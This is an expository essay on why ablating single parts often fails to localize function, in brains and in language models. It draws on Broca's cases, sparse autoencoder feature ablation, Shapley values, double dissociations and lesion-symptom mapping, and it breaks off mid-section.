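# When lesioning fails to localize function in distributed neural representations

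## What a lesion is supposed to show about where a function resides

Lesioning means removing or damaging one part of a system to learn what that part does. Neurologists have reasoned this way from permanent brain injuries, called lesions, since the nineteenth century. Physiologists temporarily silence patches of animal cortex, which is called inactivation, and researchers who study artificial neural networks overwrite selected numbers inside a model while it runs, which is called ablation. In each case, if disrupting a part removes one ability and leaves others intact, researchers infer that the lost ability depended on that part. A function is localized if it depends in this way on a small, identifiable set of parts.

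A part that is active during a task often matters little to performing it. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reliably completes a sentence like "When Mary and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a book to" with "Mary". Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, split the model's internal activity at one late point into 1,024 candidate features, each a direction in that activity that may stand for something, and found about 87 of them active on a typical sentence. Some behaved like detectors for one name, firing strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. Yet removing a name's own feature reduced the model's lead for the right name, normally about 3.7, by only 0.67 on average. After fifteen such features were removed at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences, the same share as after one was removed.

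Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. That may be right, but the name could also survive in features that nobody had labelled, since the fifteen features account for only 31% of the variation in activity at that point, against 99.7% for the full set. The model was small and the sentences all followed one template, but the pattern also appears in a larger model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of features in that model as "locally redundant".

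### Broca's inference

Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the cerebral cortex was a single undifferentiated organ, according to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*. The German physician Franz Joseph Gall then proposed that each part had its own function, and in 1861 learned societies in Paris were still arguing over whether any such division existed.

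In April 1861, a man named Leborgne came onto the surgical ward of the Bicêtre hospital with a gangrenous leg. He had lived at the hospital for twenty-one years and answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan", but he understood what people said to him, could tell the time from a watch, and showed on his fingers how many years he had been there. He died within a week. At autopsy, the surgeon, Paul Broca, found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, mostly in the frontal lobe.

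Leborgne had lost articulate speech but kept comprehension, hearing and control of his tongue, and Broca reasoned that a faculty that can be lost alone must be a separate faculty. Because the damage had spread slowly, Broca looked for its origin where the most tissue was missing, and settled on the rear half of the third frontal convolution (a convolution is a fold of the cortex). He then compared the order of the symptoms with the spread of the damage. Leborgne had been speechless but otherwise well for ten years, and over the next eleven, paralysis gradually spread over his right side. The anatomy suggested that the damage was at first confined to the frontal lobe and later reached deeper structures that control movement. Broca therefore attributed the loss of speech to the early frontal damage.

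Broca also set out in advance what different results would mean. If lesions anywhere in the brain could abolish speech, speech had no seat. If the lesions were always in the same convolution, that convolution was the seat. If they were always in the same lobe but in varying convolutions, faculties could be localized to lobes but not to individual convolutions. After examining one brain, Broca called the frontal lobe "extremely probable" as the seat of speech and left open which convolution was involved. A second patient, Lelong, had damage in the same spot, and Broca then wrote that the third frontal convolution "seems indispensable" to speech (reprinted in Hektoen International, 2021). Ten more cases followed in 1863, according to *Language and language disorders*.

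The theory that Broca was testing, which placed speech in the frontal lobes, came from Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud. Critics objected that some patients with badly damaged frontal lobes had talked until the day they died. Bouillaud's pupil Ernest Auburtin replied that such cases proved nothing, because the damage might have missed the part that mattered, and that only the destruction of every frontal convolution on both sides would count. Auburtin did say that a speechless patient with intact frontal lobes would change his mind, so the theory was not immune to evidence. But his reply gives the two outcomes of a lesion very unequal weight, because a deficit counts in favour of a region, while the absence of a deficit counts, at most, against the exact tissue that is missing.

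Even when a lesion causes a deficit, the inference that the function resides at the damaged site is less secure than it looks. Broca preserved Leborgne's brain whole and so never saw how deep the damage went. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, mapped the damage from magnetic resonance images and found that it cut connections to distant areas. They warn that the site of damage that causes a symptom need not be the site of the function. When Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe, damage to nearby white matter predicted lasting speech problems, and damage to Broca's area added nothing to the prediction. They do not dispute that the area takes part in normal speech.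 A region can normally contribute to a function even if a patient can manage without that region after some months.

### Active, decodable, necessary, sufficient

"This region handles speech" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the part is active, meaning that its activity rises when the task or subject comes up. A stronger claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a trained classifier (called a probe in work on neural networks) can read it from the activity. Neither shows that the system uses the part. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both decodability without causal effect and causal effect with little decodability in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the image patches that showed the objects, but swapping the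 activity of those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the swap did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for features of language models. Removing the features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

Necessity and sufficiency are claims about cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, turn them into scores:

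$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the part ablated}}{\text{performance intact}}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance with everything except the part ablated}}{\text{performance intact}}$$

The measured necessity depends on the choice of performance measure. Ablating Munigety's fifteen features reduced the average lead for the right name from 3.71 to 3.33, a necessity of about 0.10. When performance is measured by the share of correct answers, the same ablation gives a necessity under 0.02.

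Neuroscientists usually use "sufficient" more loosely, to mean that stimulating a region in an otherwise working brain produces the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment where electrical stimulation of one auditory area biased monkeys' judgements of sounds, while stimulation of a neighbouring area did not. This shows that activity in the first area can drive the behaviour with support from the rest of the brain, but not that the area could produce it alone.

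A region can also be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. Several studies had found the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, unnecessary for retrieving memories, yet activating cells there can be enough to bring a memory back. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes that a region is dispensable only under a defined set of conditions. It may prove necessary if the task changes or if whatever else was supporting the task is removed.

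### The parts of a language model

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, which is computed from the numbers before it. Most language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, each list has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers.

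Each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small, move information between tokens, for instance from "Mary" early in the sentence to the final word, where the model must predict what comes next. A block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

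$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell .$$

Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can cleanly subtract one component's contribution. But the subtraction changes the input to all later components, so their outputs may change too.

At the end, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts these into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. In Munigety's experiment, the right name's intact lead of 3.7 means odds of about 40 to 1. Removing one feature reduced the lead by 0.67, which halved the odds to roughly 20 to 1 but almost never changed the answer. Whether that counts as "barely any effect" depends on whether one is interested in the odds or the answer.

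Single units are mostly poor candidates for lesioning because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that networks store more features than they have units by letting features overlap. The result is a distributed representation, a code in which each item is represented by many units that also help represent other items.

### From activations to features, and how to remove one

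A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this overlap. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. Take the activations at one place in the model, a vector $x$. An encoder computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$:

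$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert ,$$

and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. People then look at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and give it a label. The label is a claim about activity. Templeton and colleagues treat the feature's influence on behaviour as a separate claim that needs its own test.

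There are two common ways to remove feature $i$. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes the longer one: encode the activations, set $f_i$ to zero, decode, add back the original rebuilding error, and put the result into the model. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) simply subtracts the feature's contribution from the stream. With a decoder of the kind above the two are the same operation:

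$$\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\, d_i\big) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The algebra also shows that the ablation leaves untouched everything the autoencoder failed to capture, $x - \hat{x}$. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that could be as much as 35% of the variance. If part of a concept is in this remainder, deleting the concept's feature will not remove that part.

The dictionary can mislead in other ways. Barez and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short", where a feature for that one word fires instead. Dictionaries also contain near-duplicates, and two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. In all these cases, a failed ablation may reflect the autoencoder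 and be only weak evidence about the model.

### Other ways to intervene

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the part's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only what varies from one input to the next. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on another input, picked at random. Zero ablation is the bluntest of the three, because a zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, and some of the damage may occur only because the input is unfamiliar to them.

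In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a component's activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts towards the first's. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to push the output towards what that direction represents.

These tools can give quite different results on the same task. In Munigety's name sentences, patching a single attention head in layer 9 fully restored the lost preference for the right name, which makes the task look sharply localized. Removing name features from the stream at the same layer made it look diffuse.

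In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, which badly hurt sums with clock times and did much less harm to other tasks. Task information was readable from the leading head, and restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results would usually justify labeling the head "time addition", but a transfer test did not support that label. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while a control activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head carried something broad about the prompt that the model needed, but it did not specifically trigger addition, so showing that the head was necessary did not establish its function.

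### Places, or no place smaller than the whole

There are two broad positions on failed lesions. The first is that functions do have places, though perhaps several each, and a null result reflects a crude method. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, call the mapping of deficits to damage the most powerful way to localize function in the human brain. They also recognize that brain areas interact. Damage to one parietal area can cause a patient to ignore half of space, and damage to a second area, in the opposite frontal lobe, can reverse it. A method that considers one location at a time will map such a case wrongly, but one that considers many together should get it right, given enough patients. People who build better feature dictionaries for language models are likewise counting on a better method to localize function.

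The second position is that some functions belong to no part smaller than the whole. The classic evidence comes from Karl Lashley's work on rats, in which the amount of cortex removed seemed to matter more than its location. A related but weaker claim is degeneracy, the idea that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy forced brain-mapping researchers, who had hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for each task, to accept that there may be none. However, degeneracy does not establish the second position, because if either of two circuits can perform a function, both have definite locations even though neither is necessary.

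The positions therefore disagree less about single lesions than about combinations. If a function has a specific location, removing some small set of parts together should abolish it and spare other functions, while removing as much elsewhere should not. If functions have no specific location, performance should decline with the amount removed, more or less regardless of where. Finding no effect from removing one part is consistent with both positions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) acknowledges that its ablation of one feature in one layer could not rule out a cause spread over several. There are also many combinations to test, since the 87 features active on one of Munigety's sentences form 3,741 pairs and more than 100,000 triples.

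## Why single lesions can miss a function that is there

A system with only two parts is small enough to list every combination of damage, and it already shows what removing one part at a time can miss. Let $N$ be the set of all parts, and let $v(S)$ be how well the system performs when only the parts in $S$ are working. The effect of removing a set $S$ is the performance lost:

$$e(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

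If $S$ is one part, $e(S)$ is the single-part effect. If $S$ contains several parts, removing them together is a joint ablation, and $e(S)$ is the joint effect.

Four hypothetical systems each have two parts, A and B, and a performance of 1 when intact. In the first, A and B independently contribute half each. In the second, each is a backup for the other, so either is enough. In the third, B works on the output of A, so the system fails unless both work. In the fourth, A and B may be active during the task, but something else performs it.

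| System | $v$, neither | $v$, A only | $v$, B only | $v$, both | $e(A)$ | $e(B)$ | $e(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bystanders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A, restoring it and then removing B gives an effect of 0 each time, for both the backup pair and the bystanders. More precise measurements won't distinguish the two systems, because they differ only when both parts are missing. Removing both parts together does distinguish them, with an effect of 1 for the backup pair and 0 for the bystanders. In the chain, single lesions overstate what each part does. Each part appears to perform the whole function, and the two effects add up to twice the system's total performance.

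Auburtin insisted on frontal damage to both sides of the brain, which amounts to requiring a joint lesion. This requirement is reasonable if either hemisphere can compensate for damage to the other. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) go further and argue that, strictly speaking, researchers can establish what each region contributes only by testing every combination of intact and injured regions.

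### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value summarizes the results of all those combinations in one number for each part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) compare it to having an orchestra repeat one piece many times, each time without some of its players. The cellist's share then reflects the difference the cello makes in every possible line-up.

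Formally, imagine switching on the parts one at a time and noting how much performance rises when part $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(P_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(R)\big) \Big]$$

Here $R$ is an order and $P_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in it. Two parts have only two orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big].$$

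For the four systems this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{independent:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5\\
\text{backup:}\quad & \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.5\\
\text{chain:}\quad & \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.5\\
\text{bystanders:}\quad & \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

and B gets the same as A each time. The Shapley value therefore finds the contributors that single lesions miss in the backup system, but it doesn't reveal how they combine. This follows from the rules that define it, which Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, set out. Parts that are interchangeable in every combination must get equal shares, and the shares must add up to the whole. Two interchangeable parts that together account for a performance of 1 must get 0.5 each, however they are wired.

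A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading, because a neuron's helpful and harmful effects can cancel out. Ghorbani and Zou mention a case where a network performs well with both of two neurons or with neither, but poorly with only one. If $v(\varnothing) = v(A,B) = 1$ and $v(A) = v(B) = 0$, removing either neuron alone destroys performance, yet each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(1) = 0$. Zavaglia and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain, the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision and a second lesion, to the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure) on the other side, partly restores it.

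The main obstacle to using the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. Eight parts have 256 combinations, while the 87 features active on one of Munigety's sentences have more than $10^{26}$. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. Zavaglia and colleagues consider this suitable for networks of up to about 100 parts, and Ghorbani and Zou use further shortcuts to apply it to image networks with thousands of parts. In patients, researchers also cannot choose which combinations of damage occur.

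### Joint effects above and below the sum

How two parts combine shows up in the gap between their joint effect and the sum of their single effects. Substituting the definition of $e$ gives

$$e(A,B) - e(A) - e(B) = v(A) + v(B) - v(A,B) - v(\varnothing).$$

The gap is 0 for the independent contributors and the bystanders, $+1$ for the backup pair and $-1$ for the chain. The joint effect is superadditive when the gap is positive and subadditive when it is negative. The gap and the Shapley values together distinguish all four systems.

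If two parts back each other up, removing both should lower performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Suppose either part is enough to raise performance from 0 to 1. Removing one from the intact system has no effect because the other still supports the function, and performance falls by 1 only when both are gone. When parts are instead added to a system that has neither, the joint effect is below the sum: either part alone raises performance by 1, and so do both together. These two cases are easy to confuse, and a researcher who reports redundancy after finding a joint lesion effect below the sum of the single effects has probably misread the result.

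A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects suggests that the parts form a chain or that performance has hit a floor (saturation). Suppose a model scores 95% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Removing A reduces the score to 35%, a loss of 60 points, and removing B reduces it to 30%, a loss of 65. Removing both cannot reduce the score by 125 points, because guessing limits the loss to 70. The joint effect will therefore be subadditive however A and B are related. The shortfall is even more extreme when parts oppose each other, as in the Sprague effect, where a second lesion undoes some of the damage from the first.

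### Many small contributions and one threshold

Backup predicts a superadditive effect, but a threshold in the performance measure can produce one without backup. Suppose twenty features of a language model each add 0.3 logits to the right answer's lead over its main rival, and the rest of the model reduces that lead by 1 logit. The intact lead is $20 \times 0.3 - 1 = 5$. Removing one feature reduces it to 4.7. Removing fifteen reduces it to 0.5, which leaves the answer right but cuts its odds against the rival from about 148 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Removing the seventeenth changes the answer, so whichever feature is removed seventeenth will look decisive, even though all twenty contribute equally.

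Measured in logits, these features contribute independently. Removing one has an effect of 0.3, and removing any fifteen has an effect of 4.5, the sum of their individual effects. Measured by whether the answer is right, removing any one feature, or any sixteen, has an effect of 0, while removing all twenty has an effect of 1. The same ablations look additive on one measure and superadditive on the other. One way to tell this case from true backup is to remove all but one part of the group. A single backup part can still perform the task, but one of these features alone would leave the right answer 0.7 logits behind.

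Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart made a similar argument about distributed representations in 1986. In such a code, each item is stored across many units, so removing one unit slightly weakens many items and usually destroys none. Performance then declines gradually as damage accumulates, which researchers call graceful degradation.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why a simple network can tolerate damage. An output unit adds up weighted inputs from the layer below, $\sum_j w_{ij} a_j$, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If every term is small compared with the total, losing one barely changes the total. If random damage leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the terms, the total shrinks to about $\alpha$ times its original size. An output that counts as correct above 0.9 needs a total of at least 2.2, so a unit whose total is normally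 10 will stay correct until about 78% of its input is gone.

*Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes an early experiment by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski on a very small network that converted the letters of twenty short words into their meanings through a layer of twenty intermediate units. When Hinton and Sejnowski removed these units one at a time, only 1.4% of the responses were wrong. Of the wrong responses, 59% were the exact meaning of a different word, usually one that looked similar or meant something similar. Someone who tested one word after one removal would almost certainly have seen no error, even though all the words had to pass through that layer.

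### Degeneracy

Degeneracy, in which different systems can do the same task, can also hide the effect of a lesion. The genetic code is degenerate in this sense, since different triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid. In 2001, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy from strict redundancy, in which the elements are identical copies. Unlike identical copies, which can replace each other on every task, degenerate elements may overlap on one task and differ on another, so a lesion with no effect on the first task may have a clear effect on the second.

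Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to brain damage in 2002. If either of two sets of regions is enough for a task, patients with damage to only one will perform normally, and studies of such patients would miss both sets. Price and Friston therefore recommended combining lesion studies with brain imaging, which can show which regions are active in healthy people and which ones a patient uses after the damage.

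Degeneracy makes joint ablation harder than the two-part example suggests. Suppose a task needs either A and B together or C and D together. Lesioning any one part has no effect. Of the six possible pairs of lesions, four abolish the function: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. Removing A with B, or C with D, has no effect because the other route stays intact. But a researcher would be most likely to remove A and B together, since they work together and are probably active at the same time. To abolish the function, the researcher has to damage every route, which requires some idea of what the routes are. Each part has a Shapley value of 0.25, so that measure would at least identify all four as contributors.

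### When a deficit points to the wrong place

Researchers can overlook a part that contributes, but they can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a deficit. $e(S)$ describes how well the remaining parts perform after $S$ is damaged. To conclude that $S$ was responsible for the lost performance, researchers must assume that the remaining parts work as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general.

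Farah traces the assumption that damage has only local effects to the view that the mind consists of modules, each working on its own information with little access to the others. If processing is instead graded, distributed and interactive, damage in one place changes how intact areas behave. Suppose that knowledge of animals consists mostly of how they look, and that these visual features normally help to activate other facts about the animal. A patient who loses the visual features may then be unable to say where an animal lives, even though the tissue that stores that fact is undamaged. Farah reinterprets three well-known deficits in this way (selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty in disengaging visual attention, and loss of overt face recognition) and finds the resulting account of the healthy mind more plausible in each case.

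Critics mostly objected to how many ideas Farah had combined. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that one can give up locality without accepting distributed representations, and that much recent work in neuropsychology had already done so. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, blamed strong modularity instead. Goel et al. (1997), in *What Is the Locality Assumption and How Is It Violated*, claimed only that Farah's argument was not rigorous enough to evaluate, not that it was wrong. Farah's point is still hard to avoid for artificial networks, because removing one component changes the input to everything after it.

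### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists guarded against some of these errors by looking for double dissociations. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses a damaged knee to illustrate why a single dissociation is not enough. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. This single dissociation does not show that walking and running use different joints, since running may simply demand more of the same joint. In a double dissociation, one patient has lost ability A and kept B, and another has lost B and kept A. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, and researchers have often taken it as strong evidence for separate modules.

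A weak double dissociation can come from damage to a single shared resource. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, and a severely injured patient scores 20% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so the two tasks may just decline at different rates as the resource is lost. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It can't explain a strong double dissociation, in which each patient outscores the other on one task, because losing more of a single resource should never improve a score.

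Two patients with reading disorders together meet the stronger test, a double dissociation. According to Bullinaria, patient CAV correctly read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. This pattern suggests that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) tested that inference on an artificial network that Plaut and Shallice had built two years earlier.

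The network learned to pronounce forty written words, half concrete and half abstract, by way of their meanings. In the direct pathway, letters activated ten intermediate units, which activated a layer of semantic features. Ten "clean-up" units, connected to the semantic features in both directions, adjusted a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. A further network converted the meaning into sounds. Both kinds of word used the same pathways. The only relevant difference was that concrete words had more semantic features, on the theory that "tart" brings more specific properties to mind than "tact".

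Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections from one pathway at a time, with fifty different random lesions at each location and severity. After losing 25% of the connections from letters to intermediate units, the network was correct on 44% of concrete words and 21% of abstract ones. After losing 70% of the connections from semantic features to clean-up units, it was correct on 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones. The network got more concrete words right after the first lesion and more abstract words right after the second, which is a strong double dissociation that a shared resource can't explain. Moderate damage to the clean-up pathway produced no reliable difference between the classes.

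The explanation is a division of labour between the direct and clean-up pathways that emerged in training. Concrete words have many features and so drive the clean-up units to values near 0 or 1, while abstract words leave many of them near 0.5. Concrete words can therefore survive damage to the direct pathway, since the clean-up units repair the result. Abstract words get little help from clean-up, but many don't need it, so they do better than concrete words when the clean-up pathway is badly damaged. The evidence from the clean-up units supports Plaut and Shallice's account, but they also expected abstract words to be closer to their final meanings than concrete words before clean-up began, and they found the opposite.

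Plaut was also concerned that individual lesions had different effects even when the amount of damage was the same. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the direct pathway mainly affected abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly affected concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. A researcher who studied only the most striking "patients" could therefore find a double dissociation within one pathway.

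Malharin and colleagues looked for the same double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in a simpler network, with no intermediate layer and two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and damaged the resulting hundred "patients" at eight levels of severity. Damage between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but some patients at every level showed the opposite. Damage among the semantic features almost always impaired concrete words more. The replication was therefore partial, and its double dissociations depend on counting any patient who did somewhat worse on one class of words. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent dissociations in another single-route network as the tails of a bell curve.

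### What defenders of dissociation reply

One of Bullinaria's two replies to such simulations is that small networks exaggerate the effect of each lesion. In a network with thirty intermediate units, he found many individual inputs that were much larger than the total they contributed to, which is possible because positive and negative inputs cancel. Removing one could change the output to almost anything, so single units were acting as small modules. With a hundred units, such inputs were rare. In his earlier work with Nick Chater, double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task requires. Plaut and Shallice's layers of ten units are easily small enough to have this problem, though their main result is an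 average over many lesions and so depends less on a few extreme cases.

The other reply is that Plaut's disagreement with earlier work is mostly about the word "module". The two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and Bullinaria is not surprised that they produce opposite deficits. This seems right, and the double dissociation correctly indicates that the network has two parts that differ in how much they matter to each kind of word. But it does not show that either part is dedicated to one kind, which is what matters most for localization, and in fact both kinds of word use both parts. Bullinaria also allows an exception to his own rule. Even a large, fully distributed network can show a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect against damage.

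A more modest defence treats a double dissociation as evidence to weigh against rival explanations, not as proof of separate modules. Chater argues that the pattern is unreliable as a general principle and that each case must be judged on its merits, but that even a single dissociation can be informative if a particular theory cannot easily explain it. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, recommend giving the same tests to two contrasting series of patients. Researchers can then check whether the difference between the groups exceeds the variation within them, and whether severity or measurement noise could account for it.

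An earlier reading network by Hinton and Shallice shows why such checks are needed. After one type of damage to its clean-up pathway, the network still read 75% of food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. Researchers who saw this pattern in a human patient might have reported a food module. When Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy of the network from different random starting weights, the same lesion did not produce this effect.

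In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) offer defenders qualified support. They removed single units from small trained networks and compared the errors with what each unit had learned to detect. Removing units with specialized roles produced specific deficits, and removing units with no interpretable role produced few or none, so in these networks a double dissociation did depend on some localization of function. But the deficits did not reveal everything a unit did. In a network that judged logical arguments, removing one unit ruined performance on "if … then" problems and caused no errors on "not both … and" problems. Removing another unit did the reverse. The errors alone suggested that each unit handled one type of problem, but the first unit was tuned to both. The network could still solve the "not both" problems without it, so this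 half of the dissociation, a single lesion with no effect, did not reveal the unit's role in them.

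## Mapping deficits to damaged areas in patients

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone could remove exactly one unit from a network, but neurologists have to work with the damage patients already have, usually from a stroke that destroyed a lot of tissue at once. To work out which part of the damage causes a deficit, researchers use lesion-symptom mapping, in which they pool data from many patients and look for places where damage is associated with the deficit. The most popular version, according to the practical guide *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, tests the brain one small location at a time.

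### One test per voxel

Brain scans consist of voxels, small cubes that are often one or two millimetres across. An expert or a program traces each patient's lesion, and software warps the scan to fit a standard template, so that a given coordinate refers to the same anatomical spot in every patient. Each lesion then becomes a list with a one for every damaged voxel and a zero for every spared voxel.

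Researchers also test each patient on the ability they want to locate. At every voxel, they compare the patients who have damage there with the patients who don't. They can use a t-test to compare average scores, or Fisher's exact test if the deficit is recorded as present or absent. Researchers call this approach mass-univariate because it runs a huge number of tests, each based only on the damage at a single voxel.

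Testing 90,000 voxels at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 4,500 false alarms if the location of the damage had nothing to do with the deficit. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/90{,}000 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring voxels often have exactly the same pattern of damage across patients, and testing them separately repeats the same test. A typical dataset may have a tenth as many distinct patterns as voxels, according to informal comparisons in *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016).

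A permutation correction accounts for this overlap. Researchers shuffle the scores among the patients, recompute the whole map, record its highest value, and repeat this at least a thousand times. A voxel on the real map is significant only if its value exceeds 95% of those maxima. False discovery rate correction is more lenient. It aims to limit false positives to a set share of the voxels that pass, often 5%.

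### A harmless location on the map

None of these corrections helps when damage to a voxel really is associated with a deficit but doesn't cause it. Suppose an ability depends on an area with two halves, A1 and A2, and damage to either half destroys the ability. Another location, B, has nothing to do with the ability but lies next to the artery that supplies both halves. Of twenty patients, five have strokes that damage A1 and B, five have strokes that damage A2 and B, and ten have strokes elsewhere. Only the first ten patients have the deficit.

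| Location | Damaged, deficit | Damaged, no deficit | Spared, deficit | Spared, no deficit | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.033 |
| A2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.033 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00001 |

Fisher's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. For A1, the probability that all five patients with damage there would be among the ten with the deficit is

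$$\binom{10}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 0.016,$$

and counting the equally lopsided split in the other direction doubles it. For B, the same calculation gives $2/184{,}756$.

The Bonferroni threshold for three tests is 0.017, so B is significant and neither half of the critical area is. B has a lower p-value because every patient with the deficit has damage there, while each half of A is intact in half of those patients. Doubling the number of patients in the same proportions would make A1 and A2 significant, with p-values of about 0.0004, but B's p-value would fall to about $10^{-11}$, so a larger study would favour the harmless location even more strongly.

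### Misplacement along the arteries

The example is adapted from *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (2014), in which Mah, Husain and colleagues measured this error in real strokes. They could not check ordinary maps for accuracy, because nobody knows the true answer independently of lesion studies, so they combined real lesions with invented deficits. They mirrored the lesions of 581 patients with acute strokes onto one hemisphere, picked a voxel, and pretended that an ability depended on that voxel alone. They labelled a patient as impaired if the lesion included the voxel, then ran the standard analysis. The error was the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the significant cluster. They repeated this for each of the 90,469 voxels that lay within at least four patients' lesions.

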